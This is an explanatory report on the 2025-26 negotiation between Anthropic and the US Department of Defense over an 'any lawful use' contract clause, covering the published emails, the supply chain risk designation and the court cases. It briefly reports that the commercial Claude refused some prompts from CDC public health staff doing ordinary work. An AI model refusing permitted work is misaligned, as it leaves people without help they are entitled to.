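# "Any lawful purpose" versus Anthropic's use restrictions in the Pentagon emails

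## The contract, the models and the clause in dispute

Between December 2025 and March 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic negotiated over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic accepted most of that but insisted on two exceptions: weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on the attack, and mass surveillance of Americans. The talks failed. President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the department declared the company a security risk, and Anthropic sued. The emails between the two negotiators are now public because of the lawsuit.

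### The parties

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its suit in California. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It first released Claude in March 2023. Claude is a large language model, software that learns patterns from massive datasets and generates text in response to requests. With access to other software tools, it can also carry out whole tasks with little human direction. Claude draws its answers from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and some of its answers are wrong but worded confidently. Much of the later argument about weapons concerns this unreliability.

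The emails were between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Michael had made his name a decade earlier as an aggressive dealmaker at Uber, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026). Financial disclosures show that he had held shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to Guardian and ProPublica reporting cited in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Michael's superior was Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense.

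The Pentagon goes by two names, the Department of Defense and the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 2025 added "Department of War" as a secondary designation. The court papers mostly use that name.

### What a usage policy is

Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. The general version prohibits using it to sell illegal drugs, exploit weaknesses in computer systems, design weapons, or watch people without their consent, among other things. These are promises in a contract, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) distinguishes from protections built into the software. The court described three layers of protection on the commercial version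 of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and binds users to the policy.

Anthropic built Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, using feedback from the agencies, which wanted better handling of classified material, stronger skills in certain languages and more sophisticated analysis of cybersecurity data. Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis. Its monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block or change an answer. The district court called the policy for defence work a purely contractual limit because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

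In 2025, the difference between the versions affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Its staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get the agency a setup suited to its work.

The written rules for government users also differed from those for civilian customers. Anthropic added a government addendum to its policy that let agencies use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which civilian customers may not do. By January 2026, the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had signed also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Every version for defence users still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The defence rule on surveillance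 was already much narrower than the commercial one, which prohibits watching anyone without consent.

### From first use to GenAI.mil

In 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with various military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The Pentagon got access largely through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov on partners' platforms.

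The government approved Anthropic and Claude for sensitive work while both prohibitions were in force. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified information.

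Anthropic and the Pentagon made their first direct agreement in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Under the contract, Anthropic would help identify uses for its models and eventually design a prototype service. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

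By Anthropic's own account, which relies on press reports, Claude was nonetheless the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its generation) on the Pentagon's classified systems in early 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael later called relying on a single company a mistake, whichever company it was. This dependence gave each side something to lose. The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, and it had a strong motive to settle the terms of that reliance.

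The dispute grew out of talks that began in autumn 2025 about a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform that gives personnel access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a new provision allowing the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept two.

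Later in 2025, according to Anthropic's complaint, the Pentagon asked for the same term across every current and future deployment of Claude. Talks that had been about adding a product were now about rewriting the terms for systems already in use, including the classified ones. Michael made the same demand of all four companies, Built In reported, and OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings.

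### One demand in several wordings

The disputed term, called here the any-lawful-use clause, has no fixed wording. In the GenAI.mil talks the phrase was "all lawful uses". Hegseth's directive of January 2026, which told officials to put the term into the Pentagon's AI contracts, used "any lawful use". In a public post on 27 February he demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose", and Vincent's report has "all lawful purposes". A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking used two versions within a few sentences when describing his conditions to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These differences do not change the demand, which is that the law alone should limit what the Pentagon does with the model, with no further restrictions from the supplier.

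This has a consequence that is easy to miss. A use restriction, meaning a contract term by which a supplier forbids certain uses of its product, adds something to the any-lawful-use clause only where the forbidden use is legal. If a kind of surveillance is already a crime, the Pentagon may not carry it out under either contract. The practical distance between the two drafts therefore depends on how much mass surveillance, and how much autonomous killing, US law currently permits. (A contractual ban may still have some value where the law is unclear, or where a breach would be hard to bring before a judge.)

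### The two exceptions

Anthropic's remaining restrictions, which the emails call "redlines", are exceptions to a general permission. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest short definitions of them. It was published on 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline.

That statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both target selection and the attack. Amodei distinguished them from partially autonomous weapons such as those in use in Ukraine, to which Anthropic did not object. The phrase in the court papers is "lethal autonomous warfare", to which the complaint usually adds "without human oversight". These definitions leave some cases unclear. For example, an air-defence gun might pick its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off. Because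 a person oversees the gun, it would seem to fall outside the exception. But nobody approves each shot, and the definitions don't specify whether the operator's failure to intervene counts as a human decision.

Mass surveillance of Americans means collecting or analysing information about them in bulk, rather than following named suspects. Amodei's example was data the government buys. Companies sell detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and he wrote that current law lets an agency buy them without a warrant. Officials call these records commercially available information. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could automatically assemble millions of them into a picture of any person's life. The exception covers analysis as well as collection because the data may already be in a government database when someone asks Claude to go through it.

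Press accounts often shorten this second exception to "domestic surveillance", as The Next Web did in its article on the emails and Fox News did in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The shorter phrase is broader than the contract term, and readers who take it literally will think Anthropic asked for much more than it did. Investigators who get a warrant and track one suspect's phone in Ohio are conducting domestic surveillance, but a ban on mass surveillance would not stop them. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions, and counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, partly takes place in the United States.

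### What followed

Hegseth invoked two statutes against Anthropic, and challenges under them go to different courts, so two cases have run in parallel since March 2026. One is before Judge Rita Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other is in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks that case. Deutscher (2026), citing CNBC, noted in *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* that the government's measures would lift completely only if Anthropic won both cases.

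- 4 December 2025: Amodei and Michael begin the exchange of emails and draft contract language that runs until 4 March 2026.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issues the directive on "any lawful use" language.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause.
- 26 February: Amodei publicly refuses.
- 27 February: Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems. OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported.
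- 2 to 4 March: Michael writes a four-page memorandum that calls Anthropic a security risk (the Michael memo). Hegseth signs the designation the next day, and Anthropic receives his letter on 4 March.
- 9 March: Anthropic files both cases.
- 26 March: Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures.
- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Next Web later described this as a reversal of Lin's order, which it was not; her order stayed in force.
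- 30 June: The emails become public. They form part of the administrative record, the file of documents that the government gave the California court to justify its decision.
- 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 10 September: Michael tells reporters that the Pentagon has moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude and expects to finish by the end of the month.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation by two votes to one, a result that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.
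- 13 October: Anthropic asks all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, a request that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported the next day.
- 20 November: With the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably grant it, on the strength of three earlier cases in which it overturned rulings for the executive.

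## What the emails say

### How they became public

Government lawyers put the emails on the public docket late on Tuesday 30 June 2026, as part of the administrative record in the San Francisco case. An agency has to hand over this record, the documents behind its decision, so that a judge can review whether they could support the decision. Anthropic had asked for a more complete record on 10 June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The emails fill roughly the first 46 pages of the file and include draft contract language that the two men sent each other.

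*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) first reported the story in the Wall Street Journal on 2 July. Gizmodo published the emails. Judge Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites many of them by page number and adds some context that the press accounts omit.

One important email had become public months earlier. In it, Michael told Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, disclosed this in a sworn declaration, which Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were “very close”* (2026) covered on 23 March. Lin cites the 4 March email from an exhibit to Anthropic's motion and the earlier emails from the government's file.

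### December and January

Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 4 December. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that lawmakers did not have this in mind when they wrote the existing law. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wanted to keep the restrictions on both uses. He offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier, and repeated the offer later in the talks.

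Better models could eventually resolve the objection about weapons, since it depends on what Claude can do reliably. The objection about surveillance depends on the law, and it gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can piece together more from the same records. The district court also attributes a technical worry about surveillance to Anthropic, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but the court bases this partly on a declaration Anthropic filed during the lawsuit.

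Then the talks stalled for several weeks. Ramkumar and colleagues reported that Amodei was ill in December, and the holidays followed. On 9 January, during this gap, Hegseth issued the directive requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The relevant part was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

When Michael got back in touch after the break, on 14 January, his superior, Hegseth, had already settled the main term for the whole department. Michael could still bargain over how a contract expressed it, but presumably he could not have dropped it without going back to him. His email conceded nothing. He was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", which The Next Web took to mean that Anthropic should move towards the Pentagon's position. That seems right, since the view to be revised is Anthropic's.

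Amodei replied the next day and explained his proposed limits in detail. He ended by saying that Anthropic made the proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their edge cases (unusual situations where a system may go wrong) and failure modes. He denied that Anthropic was second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

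In this email, Amodei conceded a good deal about authority but nothing on the two exceptions. He presented the restrictions roughly like a truck manufacturer's load limit, which reflects the maker's knowledge of what the axle can bear and leaves the customer to decide where to drive. If that had been Anthropic's only argument, test results could in principle have settled the dispute.

But Michael had reason to think the engineering reasons in the January email were not Anthropic's whole case. That same month, Amodei published a long essay that called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". This is a political argument, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Anthropic's chief science officer later swore in a declaration that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The engineering reasons may well have been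 sincere, and the weapons objection does fit them. But someone at the Pentagon who read both the email and the essay could reasonably have wondered whether any amount of testing would change Anthropic's mind.

### February

Michael rejected the proposals on 4 February, writing that the guardrails were "just not workable". He offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" and said they would otherwise go their separate ways. He also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. The Next Web describes this as rejecting a line that Amodei had drawn, which suggests that Anthropic had been willing to treat defensive systems more leniently.

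Both sides had some basis for their views on the distinction between defensive and offensive uses. Interceptors around an airfield only shoot down what comes at it, but they also keep its bombers flying, and a commander has little use for software that is allowed for the interceptors and forbidden for the bombers. Amodei, however, was worried about mistakes, and the distinction could matter for reliability because a machine that fires only at incoming missiles has an easier recognition problem than one that picks out people on the ground.

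Michael's phrase "core principles" also suggests that he saw the negotiation as partly a dispute over principle. His two main complaints were that the limits would not work in practice and that Anthropic had not accepted the principle behind the Pentagon's clause. Redrafting might have resolved the first complaint, but it could hardly have resolved the second unless Anthropic gave up the idea that a supplier may exclude lawful uses.

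In another email he referred to "the threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Government lawyers later cited this passage to show that the Pentagon had begun to doubt Anthropic during the talks. The district court instead read it as a request that Anthropic trust the Pentagon, which is the more natural reading of the words the court quotes.

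According to The Next Web, Amodei responded to the lawful-use standard by saying that US law permits domestic surveillance. This directly addressed Michael's request for confidence that the department would follow the rules. Amodei was objecting to the rules themselves, because even a fully trustworthy Pentagon that obeyed every statute could have done some of the things Anthropic wanted to exclude.

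The emails also covered smaller matters. Anthropic reported that the problem with refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was "now almost resolved". Both men complained about "noise" in the press, where anonymous sources were describing the talks and Hegseth had said that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei objected to public remarks by senior administration officials. He was also making his own case in public, including in an interview with the New York Times on 12 February.

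Three days later, on a Sunday night, Amodei wrote again, copying Heck. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the opening. He thanked Michael and offered some clarifications because he thought Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". The subject line was "Re: Thank you for the meeting and next steps", so the two sides had also met.

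Amodei treated at least part of the problem as a misunderstanding that lawyers' drafts had made worse. Eleven days earlier, Michael had described it as a disagreement about principle. Both descriptions could be partly true, because two parties can misread each other's drafts and still want incompatible things. In that case, clarifying the drafts would mostly make the extent of their disagreement clearer.

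### The meeting of 24 February

Until then, the worst outcome Michael or Amodei had raised in the published passages was that the Pentagon and Anthropic would part ways. Michael had implied this on 4 February, and Amodei had been offering to help with it since December. Hegseth raised a worse one on 24 February, when he met Amodei, Heck and others from Anthropic.

The best account of the meeting comes from Heck's declaration, which the government did not dispute. She said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" it. He did not describe Claude as unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and he attached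 two threats:

- He would immediately designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and would stop it from partnering with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency.
- Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. It would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

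Axios called the meeting "tense", and an official told it, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them". That was a much less confident account of the Pentagon's position than Hegseth had given Anthropic, but both may have been accurate. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the lawful-use term, and xAI had also agreed to deploy in some classified settings, as Fortune (2026) reported. But getting a model working inside classified systems takes much longer than agreeing to deploy it, and Claude was already working there.

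Amodei soon said publicly that the two threats were "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. The threats work together as bargaining tactics because each gives Anthropic a reason not to refuse, but they are very hard to reconcile as beliefs about the same company. No one would force a supplier they suspected of sabotage to keep supplying the armed forces. The district court relied on this inconsistency when it concluded that the Pentagon had not really feared Anthropic. Hegseth was the first to raise a possible supply chain risk, and the court also found no mention of one in the record before press coverage of the talks began.

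### A complaint with two possible dates

Amodei told Michael in an email that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". The Next Web dates the email to the day before Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That could be 26 February or 2 March, because Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March.

The earlier date, 26 February, fits the other evidence better. Fortune reported that an Anthropic spokesperson complained at that time that contract language received overnight had made "virtually no progress" and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei's complaint is similar. However, the two men were still trading drafts in the first days of March, so 2 March remains possible.

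The email's date affects how one reads the ending. If Amodei wrote it on 26 February, it would help explain why he publicly refused the Pentagon's terms that day. If he wrote it on 2 March, the parties took two days to go from a draft that seemed to delete Anthropic's whole position to one that Michael considered nearly finished.

The public exchange had become far harsher than the private one. Fortune (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. After Amodei's refusal, Michael posted that Amodei "has a God-complex" and wanted to personally control the US military.

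### The announcements of 27 February

At 3:47 pm, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and other agencies to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He also warned the company to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Amodei had been volunteering that help in private since December and had offered it again in Anthropic's public statement the day before.

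A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own announcement. He wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In what he called a final decision, he directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

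The ban on commercial activity went far beyond the Pentagon's own systems. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to order the ban, and did not defend it in court.

Both posts used the word "strong-arm" for what Anthropic had done. Lin decided that this must refer to public pressure, partly because the private negotiations had been so "staid and respectful". That inference is weaker than it looks, because a polite supplier can still have a great deal of leverage, and the Pentagon depended on Claude for classified work. An official could resent a courteous refusal from such a supplier without having read anything its chief executive told the newspapers. But Lin also had evidence from Hegseth's post, in which he attacked Anthropic's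 "sanctimonious rhetoric", and from complaints in the later designation papers about the company's statements to the press.

### "Very close here"

Agencies began to comply the same Friday. The General Services Administration said it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal staff. The Treasury secretary announced on Monday 2 March that his department was ending all use of the company's products. That day Michael completed the memo that called Anthropic a security risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation.

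The next morning Michael emailed Amodei, thanking him for sending his last draft quickly. Michael wrote that he had gone over it with the department's lawyers and "I think we are very close here". He seems to have attached new contract language, and he added that he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter about the designation the same day.

This is the most surprising message in the exchange. Michael had asked Anthropic for three months to accept a principle, and his department had punished the company for refusing, yet he now thought the remaining disagreement was small. The email does not show which side had changed its position. Anthropic may have made concessions in its last draft, or the Pentagon may have found wording it could accept.

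The district court saw "two separate courses of action" inside the government, with negotiations going fairly well while a public punishment went ahead. It thought the Pentagon might have "quietly made a deal" after making an example of Anthropic, and it took this as evidence of retaliation for the company's public statements. The government argued instead that if the designation had been about speech, the department would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out.

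The government's argument has some force, because officials who are mainly angry about criticism would usually stop talking to the critic. But it does not explain why Michael was hurrying to get a contract when the Pentagon had just declared in writing that using Anthropic's products threatened national security. A contract would not remove that kind of threat. If Michael believed that Anthropic might tamper with its models, a signed promise about permitted uses would have done little to reassure him. More plausibly, he thought the department could withdraw or narrow the designation once it had the terms it wanted. That reading fits the emails, but it leaves open whether the designation was a reprisal for criticism or a way of forcing a deal. The D.C. Circuit, ruling in September on the parallel designation, found no violation of Anthropic's free speech rights.

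The talks soon ended. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that they were under way again on 5 March. In a blog post, Amodei called that week's discussions with the department "productive conversations". Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March.

### Guardrails or access

The Next Web argued from the emails that the dispute was really about whether an AI company can bar the US military from using its models for certain purposes, rather than about access to Claude, as it had seemed. Other outlets have continued to describe it as a dispute over access. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a Reuters report from late August that called it a "standoff over military access".

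Most of the evidence supports The Next Web. The Pentagon had already been using the national security versions of Claude for about a year, and Anthropic said its government customers "only ever" praised the model's performance. Amodei offered an orderly handover if the Pentagon wanted another supplier, and his public statement promised to keep the models available in the meantime on the terms he had proposed. In the quoted emails, the two men argued about the two exceptions, and nothing in them suggests that either was arguing about whether the Pentagon could have the model.

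Access was a real issue at first because the Pentagon did not yet have Claude on GenAI.mil. It stopped being the main issue once the department demanded the same clause for every existing deployment.

But access mattered in another way, because the Pentagon was afraid of losing it. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported Michael's recollection of when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. This fear explains three things that a dispute purely about principle would not: why officials kept talking to a company they were denouncing, why Hegseth raised a law that could compel supply, and why he ordered Anthropic to keep working for six months after calling it a security risk. If Claude had been easy to replace, the Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms in January and bought something else, as Amodei had suggested.

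Hegseth's phrase "full, unrestricted access" does not really count against The Next Web. "Access" can mean having a model available or being free to use it for anything. Hegseth plainly meant the second, since his department had Claude on its systems when he wrote. In that sense, any restriction partly denies access, and his demand amounts to the any-lawful-use clause.

The Next Web went further and said the dispute was about "who decides" how the military uses AI. This describes Hegseth's and Michael's positions better than Amodei's, since he said repeatedly that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon. He claimed a right to say which jobs his company's product was for. The Pentagon would reply that the difference disappears in practice when that product is the only one installed. That argument is strongest for the classified systems in early 2026 and weakens with each competing model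 the Pentagon installs.

### What the emails leave out

The emails cover only the part of the negotiation that Amodei and Michael conducted in writing. Some of the most important conversations took place elsewhere, and any phone calls would be missing from the emails. Michael and Anthropic's leaders held a negotiating meeting on 4 December, the date of the first email. Michael later claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, based on what he said he had heard at that meeting. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a disputed exchange from early December about a hypothetical attack on the United States. No one has contradicted Heck's account of the 24 February meeting, but she was there for one of the parties.

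The government's own deliberations are almost entirely absent. Michael's memo is the only analysis in the file that supports the designation, and he finished it three days after Hegseth announced the result. The district court found no discussion of milder measures, although the statute requires the secretary to consider them. The emails also don't indicate why Hegseth chose 24 February for an ultimatum, or how closely he and the president coordinated their posts.

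The courteous tone of the emails is also an unreliable guide to what the two men thought of each other, because both were keeping a negotiation alive and spoke more freely elsewhere. Michael wrote publicly about a "God-complex" within a week of thanking Amodei for his speed. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, Amodei called much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "just straight up lies", and said that the administration disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

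That memo may also have contributed to the end of the talks. The Information published it on 4 March, the day of Michael's hopeful email. Semafor reported that the administration was furious and that the leak encouraged officials to act on their threat to designate Anthropic. This doesn't quite fit the dates, because Hegseth had signed the designation on 3 March. The leak could still explain why an agreement that looked very close on Wednesday morning had fallen through by the end of the week, but neither man gives the reason in the emails.

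## The Pentagon's case for any lawful use

In his emails to Amodei, Michael stated the Pentagon's demand more often than he argued for it. The fuller case is in Hegseth's directive of 9 January, Michael's interviews in March and August, and writing by his supporters outside the government.

### The directive of 9 January

The Department of War (2026) sent Hegseth's directive, a six-page memorandum on AI strategy, to its senior leaders, military commanders and agency heads. One paragraph near the end deals with suppliers' terms. Hegseth wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026). The order applied to all suppliers and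 did not mention Anthropic.

Hegseth gave no separate reason for the clause. The same paragraph begins with a different complaint, that ideological "tuning" might stop models from answering truthfully. But the rest of the memorandum makes his thinking fairly clear. He described military AI as a race, wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to judge risks as if the country were at war. On that view, a supplier's list of forbidden uses is another source of delay, like a slow security approval or an office that won't share its data.

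He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude still makes mistakes. Hegseth did not deny that models make mistakes, but he thought that falling behind would be worse. He may well be right about summarising reports, where a mistake usually does little harm. That is much less obvious for firing missiles, and Hegseth did not distinguish between the two.

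The directive explains why the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not why Hegseth was in such a hurry with Anthropic. When his ultimatum expired on 27 February, officials still had 131 days to carry out the directive.

### Elected officials and company executives

The argument that appealed most to outsiders was about democratic control. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and military courts can try soldiers who break the rules. The public has no such control over Amodei. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* asked what standard there could be "if not laws, which are passed by an elected Congress". It also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Michael made the same point in August, in a podcast interview that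 CDR Salamander transcribed, when he asked what more a company could want from a customer who agrees to obey the laws Congress passes.

This argument can hold even if Amodei is right about surveillance. Stratechery admitted to "tremendous discomfort" about the surveillance AI makes possible, and wanted new laws and stronger oversight. Someone could support both exceptions as policy and still object to a supplier imposing them.

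The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of authority when it upheld the designation in September. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The only outside brief supporting the government came from a think tank, the America First Policy Institute. It argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must make the decisions about war, according to the institute's summary in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. But the case was about the designation, and a retired general could consistently oppose the designation and support the clause.

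The obvious reply is that a company does not command anyone by declining to sell something. Anthropic's restrictions covered one product, and the Pentagon could still do whatever the law allowed with other software or its own staff. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* that the remedy was simply "to cancel the contract". Wiblin, who defended Anthropic, wrote that most people would have accepted that outcome. Judge Lin, who ruled against the government, also treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier as undisputed.

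Democratic control gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but it does not oblige Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's. The Pentagon answered that in early 2026 it had no other supplier for classified work. That answer makes the argument from democratic control depend on the argument about relying on one supplier.

Stratechery made a harsher argument, which it called "basic and brutal". Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stratechery argued that if AI is that powerful, no government will let a private company control it independently, though it conceded that current models are not yet that powerful. This argument would justify controlling every leading AI company, including those that signed the clause, so it does little to settle what one contract should contain. Michael has since moved towards this wider position.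 In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government.

### The limits already in place

Michael also argued that the Pentagon already had plenty of rules. He told Pirate Wires (2026) in March that the department was the biggest bureaucracy in the world, with its own policies and safety tests as well as outside regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. On surveillance, he said, "we're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security". He found Anthropic's worry about purchased data hypocritical because AI companies buy databases and collect text from the internet on a huge scale.

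Each of these points has problems. Some of the rules Michael had in mind are the department's own policies, and Hegseth's directive told Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not written into statute. As Stratechery noted, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is part of the Pentagon, so the department does conduct surveillance. The charge of hypocrisy overlooks that a government buyer can use the data to put someone under investigation, which an AI company that trains a model on that person's posts cannot do.

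Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* raised a more basic objection, that a promise of lawful use was worth little because this Department of War had largely ignored the law from the start. That objection also counts against Anthropic's restrictions, because officials who ignored statutes would presumably ignore a usage policy too, especially one that the supplier could not monitor.

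The Pentagon was less consistent about weapons. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If so, the two exceptions would have restricted almost nothing it wanted to do. But a week later Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon did want autonomous capability. His example was Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield partly based in space, which would have about 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon. Michael's account gives the Pentagon a much better reason to refuse the exceptions than Parnell's.

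### Exceptions in a crisis

Michael's main practical objection was that nobody could write the exceptions precisely enough in advance. He told Pirate Wires that he had put hypothetical attacks to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the troops sleep, and only an AI-guided laser can react in time. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. When he then asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles, by his account, Anthropic replied that this might be an exception too, but that he should call whenever he needed one. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he recalled telling them.

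Luckey raised the same difficulty about the word "defensive". He asked whether it covers protecting an asset during an offensive operation, or stationing an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that regards the carrier as a threat.

Anthropic calls the story about the phone call "patently false" and says it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version. The details have changed between tellings. A defence official described a single intercontinental missile in February, and Michael gave himself 90 seconds when he told the story in March and two minutes in August. Such small differences are to be expected in an honest recollection, but no published document establishes what Amodei said.

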